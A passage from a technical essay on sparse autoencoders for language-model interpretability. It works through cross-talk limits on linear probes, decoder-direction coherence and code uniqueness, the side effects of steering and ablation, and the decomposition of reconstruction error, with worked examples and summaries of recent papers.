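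Their illustration has two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. For example, suppose the directions are $w_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0)$ and $w_{\text{happy}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. A text with "cat" at strength 3 and "happy" at strength 2 then has the activation (4.2, 1.6). Its inner products with the two directions are 4.2 and 3.8, both too high. The probes $(1,\ -0.75)$ and $(0,\ 1.25)$ give exactly 3 and 2, because each is perpendicular to the other concept's direction. However, both probes have length 1.25, so they amplify any noise in the activation by a quarter.

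The concept directions can overlap far more than this. Garg and colleagues start with unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_N$, $p$ and $q$, all nearly perpendicular to one another. They represent concept $i$ by $c_i + \lambda p$ and read it with the probe $c_i + \lambda q$. The shared part $\lambda p$ makes the representation vectors similar but hardly affects the readings, because $p$ is nearly perpendicular to every probe. With $\lambda = 3$, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and a concept's representation vector and probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. Cross-talk can be up to 16 times that of the original $c_i$, so the construction needs more dimensions, but only by a constant factor.

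All the vectors in that case have a length of about 3.2. If no vector is longer than $\gamma$, the cosine between a concept's own two vectors is at least $(1-t)/\gamma^2$, so short vectors must be roughly parallel. Trained SAEs lie in between. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the average was 0.57. It was lower for latents whose decoder directions lay close to another latent's, which fits the cat and happy probes tilting away from each other's concepts. A latent with a cosine of 0.55 and a response of 1 to its own decoder direction needs an encoder vector of length 1.8, which nearly doubles the noise.

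### How many concepts a linear probe can separate

A third concept in the same plane makes perfect probes impossible, because no nonzero vector in a plane is perpendicular to two different lines. More generally, the matrix $EW$ has rank at most $d$, because it factors through $d$ dimensions. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) recalls that an $N \times N$ matrix has full rank if it has ones on the diagonal and no other entry is larger than $1/N$ in absolute value. So when the number of concepts $N$ is greater than $d$, at least one cross-talk entry must exceed $1/N$ in absolute value.

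One entry of that size would be harmless. The trouble comes when several concepts occur together and their contributions add up. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions it takes to read all $N$ strengths to within $t$, for every combination of up to $K$ concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. (They write $m$ for $N$ and $k$ for $K$.)

A number of dimensions of order $K^2 \log N$ is provably enough to keep the combined cross-talk from any $K$ of $N$ concepts below a tolerance $t$. If every cross-talk entry is below $t/K$, then $K$ concepts together contribute less than $t$. Random directions overlap this little once the number of dimensions $d$ exceeds about $4(K/t)^2 \ln N$, and each direction can then serve as its own probe. For 16,384 concepts and a tolerance of 0.5, this is about 2,500 dimensions for $K = 4$ and about 62,000 for $K = 20$. For a fixed $K$, the number of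 concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

No other choice of directions and probes does much better. Garg and colleagues show that every choice needs at least on the order of $K^2 \log(N/K) / \log K$ dimensions. The proof uses Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, every large enough group of concepts contains a pair with cross-talk above $t/K$ in absolute value. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some probe has cross-talk this large with at least $2K$ different concepts. At least $K$ of these cross-talk values have the same sign, so when those $K$ concepts occur together, the probe's reading is off by more than $t$.

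Nonlinear decoding needs far fewer dimensions than linear probes do, of order $K \log(N/K)$. The standard method picks the set of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the activation. Doubling $K$ then roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed, whereas for linear probes it roughly quadruples it. A network could therefore store concepts that can be recovered in principle, but not with a single inner product. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition, as opposed to linear superposition, where inner products suffice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that a linear readout can fail where sparse recovery is possible.

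The figure of 62,000 dimensions is far more than real models have, but it covers every possible combination of 20 concepts, including the worst. For a typical combination, the contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that their total is then of order $\sqrt{K/d}$. This is about 0.09 for $K = 20$ and $d = 2{,}304$, the width of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

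Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. For one fixed set of $K$ concepts and random directions, all $N$ readings are within $t$ with probability at least $1 - p$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2K}{t^2} \ln\frac{2N}{p}$$

Without noise, handling 20 concepts with a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1% requires 2,400 dimensions instead of 62,000. The logarithm appears because all 16,384 readings have to be accurate at once. A single typical latent would need far fewer dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tied encoders with a ReLU. These encoders can recover random sets of active concepts up to a size of order $d/\log N$, provided that the directions are spread almost evenly and no two are close together.

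Real networks may be less favourable than this, because Vompa's theorem assumes independent, uniformly random directions, and he acknowledges that training need not produce them. Weak concepts are also a problem, because a threshold can separate present from absent concepts only if the weakest present concept is stronger than the sum of the largest errors in the readings for present and absent concepts. If each reading can be off by up to 0.3, a concept at strength 0.5 could read as 0.2 while an absent one reads as 0.3.

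### What a bias and an activation function change

Garg and colleagues prove that an encoder's offset and nonlinear function barely help in the worst case. They let every strength be 0 or 1 and require only that a latent fires exactly when its concept is present. For $K$ below $\sqrt{N}$, this still requires at least on the order of $K^2 \log(N/K)/\log K$ dimensions. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if an input without the concept gives a higher reading than an input with it, no offset can make the latent fire only on the input with the concept.

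The result covers any non-decreasing function applied to each latent separately, including JumpReLU. TopK differs slightly because its cut-off depends on the other latents, although Vompa places TopK encoders in the same linear regime. An encoder must revise its code in several steps to go beyond this limit.

Thresholds do help across several layers, because they can remove small errors before they accumulate. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two theoretical constructions. One uses approximate linear readings and can imitate circuits about $d^{3/2}$ wide, while the other applies a threshold after each stage and has a capacity of nearly $d^2$.

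### A limit on total cross-talk

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use SAE latents to fine-tune models for safety, and their theory includes a formal limit on cross-talk. They write the code as $z = Ds + e$, where the code error $e$ has no entry larger than $\eta$. They assume feature correspondence, with $k_i$ as the latent of concept $i$ and $d_{\min}$ as the minimum response. The cross-talk of that latent must satisfy

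$$\sum_{j \ne i} D_{k_i,\,j}^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the number of task concepts, which are concepts whose average strength differs between two sets of texts, such as safe and unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues select latents by comparing their average activity on the two sets. Their proof that this finds the right latents applies only when $\varepsilon$ is small. For $r = 16$, $\varepsilon$ can be at most $0.51\,d_{\min}$, even if there is no code error and all task concepts differ by the same amount.

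A purely linear encoder cannot come close to this if there are many more concepts than dimensions. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues give the following calculation, which uses only the rank of $D = EW$:

1. Keep only the rows of $D$ that belong to the concepts' own latents, and order them so that each latent's response to its own concept lies on the diagonal. Divide each row by its diagonal entry. The resulting $N \times N$ matrix has ones on the diagonal and rank at most $d$.
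2. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, equals $N$. For any square matrix, the square of the trace is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries therefore sum to at least $N^2/d$.
3. The diagonal accounts for $N$ of that sum, which leaves at least $N^2/d - N$ for the cross-talk, or $N/d - 1$ per row on average. At least one row reaches the average. Undoing the division multiplies its squared entries by at least $d_{\min}^2$.

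Some latent therefore has squared cross-talk of at least

$$d_{\min}^2\left(\frac{N}{d} - 1\right)$$

The three arrows in the plane meet this limit exactly. There $N/d - 1 = 0.5$, and with untilted encoder vectors each latent has squared cross-talk of $0.25 + 0.25$. (The same trace inequality, applied to decoder directions, leads to the Welch bound on their overlap.)

Combined with the condition on cross-talk, the limit gives

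$$\varepsilon \ge d_{\min}\sqrt{r\left(\frac{N}{d} - 1\right)}$$

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with $N = 16{,}384$ latents on Gemma-2-2B, where $d = 2{,}304$, and a subspace of $r = 16$ dimensions. For these values, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $9.9\,d_{\min}$, nearly 20 times the permitted $0.51\,d_{\min}$. A fixed offset in the encoder makes no difference because it cancels when one average is subtracted from another.

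This calculation assumes that every latent has a concept. The true number of concepts, $N$, is unknown, but the limit already exceeds $0.51\,d_{\min}$ once $N$ is above 2,341, which is only 37 more than the number of dimensions. For a linear encoder, the condition therefore rules out almost all superposition, even though superposition is the reason for using an SAE.

A latent's responses to other concepts can break the condition even if each one is small. With random directions and a tied encoder (one whose encoder vectors equal the concept directions), a typical cross-talk entry is $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. Each latent has 16,383 such entries, and their squares add up to 7.1. The condition allows a total of only 0.016, which is enough for about 37 entries of this size. This total includes every concept, even though only a few are present in any one text.

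### Suppressing small responses

The rank argument fails when the encoder is nonlinear. In the plane example, an encoder with a ReLU maps the three concepts, fed in one at a time, to the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These codes form a matrix of rank 3, although the activations have only two dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, an offset of −0.2 would easily remove responses of around 0.02.

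Filtering out interference with an offset works less well when many concepts occur together. With 16,384 concepts in random directions, 20 of them present at strength 1, and a tied encoder, the interference in a typical latent is about 0.09. At an offset of −0.2, around 260 latents would fire although their concepts are absent. An offset of −0.4 would prevent practically all of these false activations, but it would also prevent the detection of most concepts weaker than 0.4. Strict selection can also cause missed detections in trained SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent with the right decoder direction can still almost never fire, because TopK keeps selecting other latents with higher activations.

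An encoder can also have less cross-talk between some pairs of concepts and more between others. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured the inner product of one latent's encoder vector with another latent's decoder direction. These products were close to zero for pairs that were often or strongly active together, even though the pairs' decoder directions tended to point the same way. The rank limit applies only to the total over all concepts, so an encoder can reduce cross-talk between these pairs and leave more between concepts that are rarely active together, where it does little damage, as the tilted encoder vectors in the plane do.

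This is encouraging but indirect evidence about cross-talk between concepts. The true concept directions are unknown, so Costa and Tolooshams had to use the SAE's own decoder directions instead. If a latent mixes two concepts, the product could be near zero despite a response to one of them.

Costa and Tolooshams also looked at tied encoders that could learn an offset. If $\rho_{kl}$ is the cosine between decoder directions $k$ and $l$, their theory predicts an offset for latent $k$ of

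$$c_k = -\sum_{l \ne k} \rho_{kl}\, \mathbb{E}[z_l \mid z_k > 0]$$

which is minus the average interference on the inputs where the latent is active. The learned offsets came close to this, especially for TopK. But one fixed number can cancel only the average. If a latent's interference is 0.3 on half of those inputs and −0.1 on the other half, the best offset is −0.1, and errors of 0.2 remain on every input.

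### Counting interference as code error

The formula $z = Ds + e$ does not determine how to divide the code between $Ds$ and $e$. One can set all off-diagonal entries of $D$ to zero and count the interference as code error. Then $\varepsilon = 0$ for any number of concepts, and only the concepts present in a given text contribute to $e$. A nonlinear encoder requires some such choice anyway, because its response to one concept depends on which others are present.

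However, the bound $\eta$ has to hold for every latent on practically every input. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the proof by Wang and colleagues requires $4\eta$ to be smaller than $d_{\min}$ times the smallest difference in average strength between the two sets of texts. If strengths are at most 1, that difference is also at most 1, so $\eta$ must be below 0.25 when $d_{\min} = 1$. Vompa's formula guarantees this in 2,304 dimensions for at most four concepts at a time, with a failure rate of 1%, but the Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues had 80 or 160 active latents per token. The smallest difference would also usually be well below 1, because even a task concept is absent from many texts, so $\eta$ would have to be even smaller.

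Counting interference this way also overstates its effect on a comparison of averages over two sets of texts. A concept that is equally strong in both sets adds the same amount to each average, so a linear encoder's response to it cancels in the difference. Most of the interference counted in $\eta$ would cancel this way.

### Cross-talk from the task concepts alone

Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in the average strength of concept $i$ between the two sets of texts. For a linear encoder, the difference in the average activity of latent $k$ is

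$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{k,i}\,\Delta_i$$

Wang and colleagues assume that $\Delta_i$ is zero for every concept outside the task. Only $r$ of the $N$ terms then remain, and the sums in their proof do run over the task concepts alone. The proof therefore needs less than the condition they state. If $T$ is the set of task concepts, it is enough that

$$\sum_{i \in T,\ k_i \ne k} D_{k,i}^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{r} \quad \text{for every latent } k$$

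A latent may respond to any number of other concepts, as long as it responds little to the task concepts that belong to other latents.

Superposition is compatible with this weaker assumption. For random directions and a tied encoder, each squared entry is about $1/d$, so the sum is about $r/d$ and $\varepsilon$ is about $r/\sqrt{d}$, which no longer depends on the total number of concepts. With $r = 16$ and $d = 2{,}304$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.33, below the permitted 0.51.

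The value 0.33 is for a typical latent, but the assumption has to hold for all of them. The worst of 16,384 random latents would be at about 0.57, slightly too high for the proof. In practice the selection would probably still work, because the proof allows for all the contributions to a latent adding up in the most harmful way. If every task concept differs by 1 between the two sets, the largest difference among the other latents would be about 0.33, while the task latents would stay above roughly 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

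Assuming random directions may underestimate the cross-talk among task concepts. With 16 task concepts, the typical cross-talk between one task latent and another task concept can be at most 0.033. Safety concepts are presumably related, and if their directions had cosines of 0.1 with each other, a tied encoder would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.5. The results of Costa and Tolooshams suggest that an untied encoder could do better, at least for concepts that often occur together. The number of task concepts also matters, since $r/\sqrt{d}$ exceeds the permitted value at $r = 25$. Wang and colleagues used 50 latents from one layer in a test that amplified safety-related latents. If each latent stood for a separate task concept, $\varepsilon$ would be about 1.04 even with random directions.

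The assumption that all other concepts are equally strong in both sets is also unlikely to hold exactly, but small differences have little effect. If each of the roughly 16,000 other concepts differed by 1% of a task concept's difference, in random directions, the result would change by about 0.03 for a typical latent and about 0.11 for the most affected one. A large difference in a single unrelated concept is more serious. If the unsafe answers were also much longer, a latent for long answers would pass the threshold, however much cross-talk was reduced.

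For a nonlinear encoder, the unrelated concepts no longer cancel exactly, because whether a small contribution from a task concept pushes a latent over its threshold can depend on everything else in the text. The remainder counts as code error, so the weaker assumption still requires a small $\eta$.

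## Overlap between decoder directions

An encoder can reduce cross-talk by tilting its vectors, but this doesn't change the overlap between decoder directions. That overlap helps determine whether a different set of latents could have given the same reconstruction. It also determines how far steering with one latent moves the activation along the directions of others.

The usual summary for a whole dictionary is its coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions:

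$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |u_i \cdot u_j|$$

A dictionary's coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions, so a single pair can determine it. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and "whose" had a cosine of 0.74, so their dictionary has a coherence of at least 0.74, however well the other directions are spread. Opposite directions count as full overlap because coherence ignores the cosine's sign.

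### How small coherence can be

The trace inequality that limited total cross-talk also limits coherence. Applied to the $n \times n$ table of inner products between decoder directions, it leaves a sum of at least $n^2/d - n$ for the squares of the $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries. The largest of these squares is at least as big as the average one, so

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound. The three arrows in the plane meet it exactly, since it equals 0.5 for $n = 3$ and $d = 2$. A dictionary can meet the bound only if every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine, and SAE training doesn't optimize for that. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) also list stronger versions of the bound for very large dictionaries in *Superposition Without Interference?*. In 2,304 dimensions, the next version doesn't constrain the overlap below about 2.7 million latents.

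### When a sparse code is unique

Low coherence can guarantee that only one sparse code fits a given reconstruction. The classical condition, which Miller and colleagues restate and prove, is

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

If it holds, no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each can give the same reconstruction. The reason is short:

1. Suppose two such codes do give the same reconstruction. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the decoder directions weighted by these entries sum to zero.
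2. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value among the entries, and let it belong to latent $j$. Take the inner product of the weighted sum with $u_j$. Latent $j$ contributes $M$ in absolute value, and each of the other $2k - 1$ latents contributes at most $M\mu$.
3. These contributions can cancel only if $(2k-1)\mu \ge 1$, which the condition rules out.

The table applies this to two common sizes. The figures for random directions are estimates of the coherence of an untrained dictionary.

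| Dictionary | Lowest possible coherence | Active latents covered | Coherence of random directions | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ = 2,304, $n$ = 16,384 | 0.019 | 26 | about 0.12 | 4 |
| $d$ = 768, $n$ = 4,096 | 0.033 | 15 | about 0.19 | 3 |

The limits of 26 and 15 are best cases. A trained dictionary usually has some pairs with much larger cosines, and a single pair with a cosine of 1/3 or more limits the guarantee to one active latent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trained SAEs of the smaller size on the language model Pythia-160M with 40 active latents, which is too many for any dictionary of that size to satisfy the condition.

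Codes can still be unique when the condition fails, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which every other latent has the largest possible weight, the largest possible overlap and the most harmful sign. For the three arrows, the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active latent. But if codes cannot be negative, every activation in the plane has exactly one code with at most two active latents. Some activations have more than one such code if negative values are allowed, because $w_1 + w_2 = -w_3$.

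In a larger example, Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Forty directions were active at a time, whereas the condition would cover about three. Two training runs of their best SAE variant still produced almost the same dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.999 between matched directions, and the sets of active latents agreed almost perfectly.

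In other dictionaries the ambiguity is real. Take four directions in a plane:

$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad u_2 = (0,\ 1), \quad u_3 = (0.894,\ 0.447), \quad u_4 = (0.447,\ 0.894)$$

The activation (3, 3) can be written as either $3u_1 + 3u_2$ or $2.24u_3 + 2.24u_4$. Both codes are non-negative, have two active latents and reconstruct the activation exactly. A penalty on the sum of the code's entries would be lower for the second, but a TopK SAE has no basis for choosing between them because both have the same error and meet the same sparsity limit. Nelson and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that two encoders with the same decoder can have equal error and still activate different latents.

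### Checking only latents that are active together

Coherence depends on a single pair of directions, whereas the restricted isometry property concerns whole groups. A dictionary has this property at level $\delta$ for groups of size $m$ if every code $z$ with at most $m$ active latents satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \Big\|\sum_i z_i u_i\Big\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

The reconstruction (ignoring the fixed vector $b$) then has nearly the same length as the code. Perpendicular directions have $\delta = 0$, and two directions with cosine $\rho$ have $\delta = |\rho|$. If $\delta$ is below 1 for groups of $2k$ directions, codes with $k$ active latents are unique, because the difference between two distinct codes cannot produce a reconstruction of length zero. The earlier condition is a special case, since $\delta$ is never more than $(2k-1)\mu$.

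The inequality is hard to check because it must hold for every possible group. With 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, there are about $10^{170}$ groups of 80.

Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version, which they use in a theorem on identifiability. They draw two inputs from the data, take all the latents active on either one, and require the inequality to hold only for groups formed this way. Two nearly identical directions then don't violate the condition if no such group contains both. But any guarantee holds only for data like those used in the check.

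Their measurements do not give $\delta$ itself. For a group $S$, they compute

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} (u_i \cdot u_j)^2$$

This quantity is the total squared cosine between a latent and the rest of its group, averaged over the group. It also equals the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of the group's matrix of inner products, whereas $\delta$ is the largest deviation. To save computation, they take the 80 latents with the largest encoder values on one input instead of combining pairs of inputs. They expect these latents to include the most troublesome overlaps.

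| SAE | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image model) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.163 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.159 |
| AbsTopK with regulariser | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| AbsTopK with regulariser and multistep encoder | 0.132 | 0.137 |

AbsTopK keeps the values with the largest magnitude, including negative ones, so one latent can cover both a direction and its opposite. The regulariser adds a multiple of $R$ to the training loss. AbsTopK alone left the Pythia value at 0.183, so the fall to 0.114 came from the regulariser.

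For comparison, the expected squared cosine of a random pair of directions in 768 dimensions is 1/768, so a group of 80 random directions would have $R = 79/768$, or about 0.10. The regularised Pythia dictionary is close to this, while the TopK dictionary has nearly twice as much overlap among latents that respond to the same input.

A group with $R = 0.10$ is not necessarily close to perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues run from about 0.46 to 1.75, so $\delta$ is around 0.75. Because $R$ is an average, it can also be low when the codes are ambiguous. If a group of 80 contains two identical directions and all other pairs are perpendicular, $R$ is only 0.025, but $\delta$ is 1.

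Adding the regulariser to AbsTopK hardly changed activation error (0.177 without it, 0.179 with it). Nelson and colleagues also compared the active latents from separate training runs by dividing the number active in both codes by the number active in either. With the regulariser, this agreement rose from 0.398 to 0.472 when a standard sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes from the Pythia dictionaries, but fell from 0.631 to 0.526 when the SAEs' own encoders computed them. Lower overlap made the codes easier to recover in principle, but the encoders did not benefit.

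### Average overlap across a dictionary

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give a formula for the mean squared cosine that avoids going through them one by one:

$$\overline{\rho^2} = \frac{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^4 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. The sum of their fourth powers equals the sum of all squared entries in the table of inner products, and subtracting $n$ removes the diagonal's contribution. For the three arrows, both squared singular values are 1.5, so the mean squared cosine is $(4.5 - 3)/6 = 0.25$, which matches the pairwise cosines of −0.5.

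The mean squared cosine $\overline{\rho^2}$ also limits the number of strongly overlapping pairs. Each pair with an absolute cosine of at least $\tau$ adds at least $\tau^2$ to the sum of squares, so the fraction of such pairs is at most $\overline{\rho^2}/\tau^2$, and a latent has on average at most $(n-1)\overline{\rho^2}/\tau^2$ such partners. Suvorikova and colleagues also give a version that weights latents by their average squared activity, so that pairs of rarely active latents contribute little.

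The limit on partners is loose. With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, $(n-1)\overline{\rho^2}$ is at least 6.1, so even for a dictionary with the lowest possible $\overline{\rho^2}$, the limit allows 24 partners per latent with cosines of 0.5 or more, while random directions would almost certainly have none.

A dictionary can have a low mean squared cosine and still contain duplicate directions. For example, if 8,192 directions cover the 2,304 dimensions evenly and each is used twice, the mean squared cosine of the resulting 16,384 directions is as low as it can be, yet every latent has an exact copy and the coherence is 1. Miller and colleagues use "self-coherence" for the mean squared cosine in most of their paper, but the uniqueness condition depends on the maximum, so a dictionary can score well on their measure and still have ambiguous codes.

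### What overlap does to steering and ablation

Let $\theta$ be the angle between $u_i$ and $u_j$. If we steer by adding $c\,u_i$ to an activation, its component along $u_j$ changes by

$$u_j \cdot (c\,u_i) = c\cos\theta$$

Ablation sets latent $i$ to zero, which subtracts $z_i u_i$ from the reconstruction and so removes $z_i \cos\theta$ along $u_j$. Adding along $u_i$ spills over onto $u_j$ by the same share, $\cos\theta$. For the "the" and "whose" latents, adding 10 along one direction adds 7.4 along the other. With a cosine of 0.02, it would add only 0.2.

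Small overlaps can build up when we steer with many latents at once. If 50 latents each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same other direction, adding $c$ along all 50 adds $5c$ along that direction. If the cosines have mixed signs, most of this cancels.

A larger component along a concept's direction does not necessarily mean that the model treats the concept as stronger. In the earlier example, "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8), so adding 1 unit of "cat" adds 0.6 along the "happy" direction. A later layer that reads "happy" along that direction would detect the increase, but one that uses the probe (0, 1.25) would not, because this probe is perpendicular to "cat". How much the spill-over matters therefore depends on how the rest of the model reads the activation.

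Suvorikova and colleagues construct extreme cases by treating the rest of the model as a fixed linear map. Two perpendicular directions have identical effects on the output if the map depends only on the sum of the components along them. Two nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their effects are opposite if the map depends only on the second entry. Nobody has shown that trained models behave like this. But the constructions show that decoder cosines cannot guarantee small side effects, so researchers have to measure side effects in the model's behaviour.

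Another form of ablation removes the activation's whole component along $u_i$, whether or not latent $i$ is active. Suppose a text has "happy" at strength 2 and no "cat", so its activation is (1.2, 1.6). An accurate "cat" latent is inactive here, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Removing the whole component along "cat" leaves (0, 1.6), which reduces the component along "happy" from 2 to 1.28, a loss of 36%, or $\cos^2\theta$.

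### Penalising overlap to isolate interventions

Miller and colleagues tested whether a dictionary with less overlap allows cleaner interventions. They first derive a limit on the side effects. In their model, later layers read each concept's strength by taking an inner product with its decoder direction, so any overlap passes straight into the output. They compare the output probabilities after an ideal intervention with those after an actual one that adds $c$ to one latent. If $k$ random latents are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference, averaged over latents, is at most

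$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2\,(n-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}\,(k\sigma^2 + c^2)$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the map from strengths to output scores can stretch a vector. The limit gets smaller as the mean squared cosine falls, but it is too loose to be of much use for their experiment. Their SAE had 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so $(n-1)\overline{\rho^2}$ is at least 27, and they set the inserted latents to 200. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, so at $c = 200$ the limit is uninformative unless $\|A\|$ is below about 0.002. The assumption about how later layers read concepts also excludes tilted probes.

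The experiment is better evidence. It had two stages:

1. They took an existing TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B and trained it further on mathematical word problems, with 20 active latents. The loss included a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of squared cosines. To save computation, they applied the penalty at each step to 1,024 randomly chosen latents, so any given pair came up about once in 4,096 steps.
2. They froze the decoder and placed the SAE in the middle of the model, so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model's attention layers and the rest of the SAE to work with this decoder.

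They did this with no penalty and with $\lambda$ at $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Overlap fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy on a standard set of word problems did not change significantly.

The main test used 12 latents that represented male first names. In 30 problems, the intervention switched off the latent for the name in the question and inserted the latent for one of the other 11 names, which gave 3,960 cases. An isolated intervention should change the name without affecting the arithmetic. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared under both conditions, and accuracy was similar. In another example, the latent for "Mike" was replaced with one for aquariums, and the model solved the problem correctly, with "Aquaman" as the name.

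Other measures gave weaker support. The share of the original answer's tokens that reappeared in the same order after the swap rose only from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strictest one, and the two milder penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. When animals were swapped, the new word appeared slightly more often, up from 90.6% to 93.4%. On a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, the new name again appeared more often as the penalty rose.

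Less overlap may well have caused the improvement with names, but the strictest penalty also left about a third fewer latents in use. The fine-tuning matters more for interpreting the result because it adapted the model to the decoder. The result shows that one can build a model in which these interventions work better, but not that the penalised directions were closer to those the original model used. The tests were also fairly easy, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because a character's name has no bearing on the answer to a sum.

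### Low overlap and correct directions

An SAE's decoder directions can have no overlap and still not match the concepts. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE learns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The learned directions are perpendicular, so the coherence is 0, but each is 45° away from the nearest concept. If feature coefficients can be negative, the learned directions can also reconstruct every activation in the plane. Principal component analysis always produces perpendicular directions, whatever the concepts are. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.12, even though they don't represent any concepts.

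High overlap is just as hard to interpret and may be a sign of absorption. In the example with pets, the "dog" latent had a cosine of 0.71 with the general "pet" latent, although the two concepts were perpendicular. Suvorikova and colleagues give the general formula. If the general concept is $c$ times as strong as the specific one wherever both occur, the combined latent has a cosine of $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ with the general direction. A penalty on overlap could help by penalizing the combined latent.

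Decoder directions may also overlap because the concepts themselves do. Unrelated concepts are usually expected to have nearly perpendicular directions, but a model could reasonably store "dog" and "wolf" with a large shared component, since much of what follows from one also follows from the other. Costa and Tolooshams found overlap between latents that are often active together. This could reflect real similarity between concepts or errors such as absorption, and the cosines alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

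If the concepts' own directions overlap, removing the overlap from the decoder directions makes them less accurate. "Cat" and "happy" in the earlier example are 53° apart, so making their decoder directions perpendicular by turning both equally would move each 18° away from its concept. The regulariser of Nelson and colleagues particularly risks this error because it acts on latents that respond to the same input, which are the most likely to represent related concepts. On Pythia-160M, adding the regulariser to AbsTopK made little difference to how well latents matched human labels. Simple classifiers built on the latents had an accuracy of 0.906 without it and 0.907 with it.

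## What reconstruction error contains and what lowering it can cost

The remaining assumption is that the SAE leaves little error, which usually refers to the activation error $x - \hat{x}$. This error is separate from errors in the code or in the decoder directions, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the concepts. But if, for example, 20% of the variance is unexplained, the cause could be concepts without latents, latents with wrong directions, or an encoder that misses weak concepts.

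### Splitting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a looser version of the additive picture. They suppose that an SAE learns the $m$ most common concepts, and that the activation may also contain a dense part, such as noise, which no short sum of directions can express. Leaving out the fixed vector $b$, the error is then

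$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i > m} s_i w_i \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} (s_i w_i - z_i u_i) \;+\; \mathrm{dense}(x)$$

The first sum contains the concepts that have no latent, and the second contains the errors on concepts that have one. Nobody can compute these terms directly, because the true directions $w_i$ are unknown. Engels and colleagues instead measure how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict.

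For example, suppose there are three perpendicular concepts and the SAE has latents only for the first two. The error is always $s_3 w_3$, and a linear map that keeps only the component of $x$ along $w_3$ predicts it exactly. Now suppose the latent for concept 1 ignores strengths below 0.5. The resulting error is 0 at strength 0, 0.4 at strength 0.4 and 0 at strength 1. No straight line passes through these three points, so a linear map cannot predict this error exactly.

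The method has three steps:

1. Fit a linear regression from the activation to the error. Engels and colleagues used 150,000 activations for the fit and about 97,000 others to test it. The predicted part is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.
2. Repeat this for SAEs of different widths with a similar L0, about 60. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance, so they extend it as a horizontal line.
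3. Fit a curve to the total unexplained share, consisting of a power law in the width plus a constant. The constant estimates what even an extremely wide SAE would leave unexplained.

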